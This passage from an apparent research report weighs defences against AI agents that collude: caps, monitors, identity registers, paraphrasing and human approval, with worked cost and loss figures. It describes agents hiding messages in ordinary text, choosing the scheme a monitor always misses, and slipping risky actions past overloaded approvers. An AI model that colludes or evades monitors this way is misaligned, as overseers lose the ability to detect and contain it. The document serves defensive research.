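A single careless owner can also expose everyone else. If each of 100 owners independently has a 99% chance of securing its agents properly, the chance that all of them do so is 37%. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that regulators can't rely on compliance by the largest firms alone, and that voluntary rules are unlikely to be enough.

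Nobody has the information to design limits for the whole system. Model developers know their models but not how customers combine them. Customers know their own agents but not the other agents they will interact with, and regulators know less about both the models and the agents.

### Platforms, protocols and identities

A platform's owner can still set limits without owning the agents that use it. The company with two haulage firms can't inspect their agents, but it can decide what a bid may contain and when to reveal the results. *Secret Collusion* describes platform designers as the last line of defence against some attacks that no outside monitor can detect. But bidders can leave a platform with strict rules, so a platform that competes for business has a reason to keep its rules loose.

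Shared protocols could apply limits across many platforms. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let agents find each other and delegate work. The nonprofit Linux Foundation now oversees both. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, neither protocol specifies enforceable limits on actions, records good enough for an audit, or a way to detect collusion. They cite proposals by Chan and colleagues for shared infrastructure that would fill such gaps, but neither protocol includes it yet.

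Verified identities would let a platform apply a cap to each owner instead of each agent, so an owner couldn't avoid the cap by running 50 agents. They would also help investigators trace harm to someone responsible. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that, as of spring 2026, the US standards agency NIST was consulting on identity and permissions for agents, Singapore had published voluntary guidance that recognised the risk of unintended coordination between agents, and the EU's AI Act did not mention risks from several agents interacting.

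Identities alone don't prevent collusion, since two identified agents can still hide messages in ordinary text. Identities can even help colluders recognise each other. A platform could reduce this problem by verifying identities itself and hiding them from the other agents, as the US regulator did with bidders in its 2008 spectrum auction.

Somebody also has to run the identity register. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that a central operator could control access to the market. A decentralised register avoids that danger but may never attract enough users, because joining brings little benefit until others have joined.

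### The running costs of detection

Monitoring also has costs, many of which continue for as long as the agents run. Suppose the payment company uses a monitor as good as the best probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on agents' free choices. In 100,000 episodes with 100 cases of collusion, it would raise 45 true alarms and 999 false ones. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the company would spend 522 hours, or almost 12 hours for each case it catches. Investigating the alarms would be worthwhile if each case cost the company €10,000, but not if it cost €100.

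Architectural limits can create the same kind of work. If the company rejects invoices more than 2% above the purchase order, and shipping costs push 3% of honest invoices over that limit, people have to review about 3,000 of them. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. These invoices are effectively false positives, and a fair assessment of the rule would include the time spent reviewing them.

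Monitors also take computing power and may delay messages. *Secret Collusion* notes that false alarms can disrupt the whole network of agents, for example if agents have to stop work during an investigation. It therefore calls for research into detectors that are more efficient as well as more accurate. Paraphrasing also adds delays, whereas a program that compares two amounts adds almost none.

A monitor that reads every message also reads any customer data in it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider this conflict between security and privacy unresolved. Keeping full records for later investigation increases the privacy risk, and the records can become very large. Some architectural defences, such as the firewall that gives a travel assistant a region instead of a home address, reduce the data in circulation, while others, such as identity registers, collect more.

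Monitors that use activations also need access to the models. *Secret Collusion* suggests that cryptographic proofs might let an auditor check a model without seeing its parameters, but presents this as a topic for research.

### Matching the defence to the stakes

The two approaches can cover for each other's weaknesses. A cap limits how much colluders can take each day, and detection limits how many days they have. If the company holds every payment for a while before releasing it, then

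maximum loss = daily cap × (days until discovery − days on hold)

With a daily cap of €10,000, a seven-day hold on payments and a stock count that exposes the fraud within 30 days, the company loses at most €230,000. If nothing exposes the fraud, the company can keep losing up to €10,000 a day. Without a cap, the agents could empty the account on the eighth day, when the first payments leave the hold.

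The right combination depends on how much damage an action can do and whether anyone can undo it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that reversibility should determine where to put hard stops and human approval, and which actions no agent should take alone. They point out that much harm can only be contained. A company can change a leaked password, for example, but can't take back the data that someone has already copied with it. Applied to the agents in this report's examples, the principle might look like this:

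| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small harm | Check a sample afterwards and correct errors | Cap the total, because small losses add up |
| Large harm | Hold the action while someone checks it | Require independent evidence and human approval |

For a refund of €20, a random check may be enough. A bank that lets an agent send notices about customers needs stricter limits, because it can't take back information once a rival has it.

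Human approval works only if people have time to consider each request. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that a single operation by five agents can produce five approval requests, and that people who receive too many will approve requests without reading them. A short description such as "Update customer record" can also hide a risky change to a database. Nguyen and colleagues identified these risks with help from a language model and an expert reviewer but did not measure them. The warning supports reserving human approval for the most serious actions.

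Architectural defences can also make detection easier. An agent that chooses from 16 fixed replies normally varies far less than one that writes freely, so a company can learn its usual pattern from fewer examples. Paraphrasing can make detection harder, because it can erase evidence along with the hidden message, so a company that uses it should keep the original messages for investigators.

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues judged that monitoring and standard security measures together would probably contain collusion by the models of the time. They based this judgement on those models' limited ability to hide messages, so it is weaker evidence that the same combination would work today.

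### What a fair comparison would measure

To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would have to test them on the same tasks, against the same colluding agents, and with the same budget for computing and human review. The colluding agents would need to know how each defence works and have time to adapt to it. Researchers would then measure, for each defence, the largest loss these agents could cause and how much useful work honest agents completed.

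Existing experiments measure only parts of this. The ChatDev test measured lost work but not what colluders could gain. Hagag and colleagues measured useful work and misuse, but not collusion. Mohsin and Rahman measured how often monitors caught colluders, but not how much damage undetected colluders could do.

The choice of adversary can reverse the result. Suppose colluders have ten possible schemes, each worth €100,000. A monitor stops nine of them before any money leaves but always misses the tenth, while a cap limits every scheme to €20,000:

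| Defence | Average loss over the ten schemes | Loss if colluders choose the best scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Cap | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The monitor does twice as well as the cap against colluders who pick a scheme at random, but the cap does five times as well against colluders who know the monitor's weakness. If the cap also blocked a tenth of honest work and the monitor blocked almost none, the company might still prefer the monitor for small payments. Researchers should test each defence at several levels of strictness, because a higher cap or a monitor with more false alarms could change which one does better.
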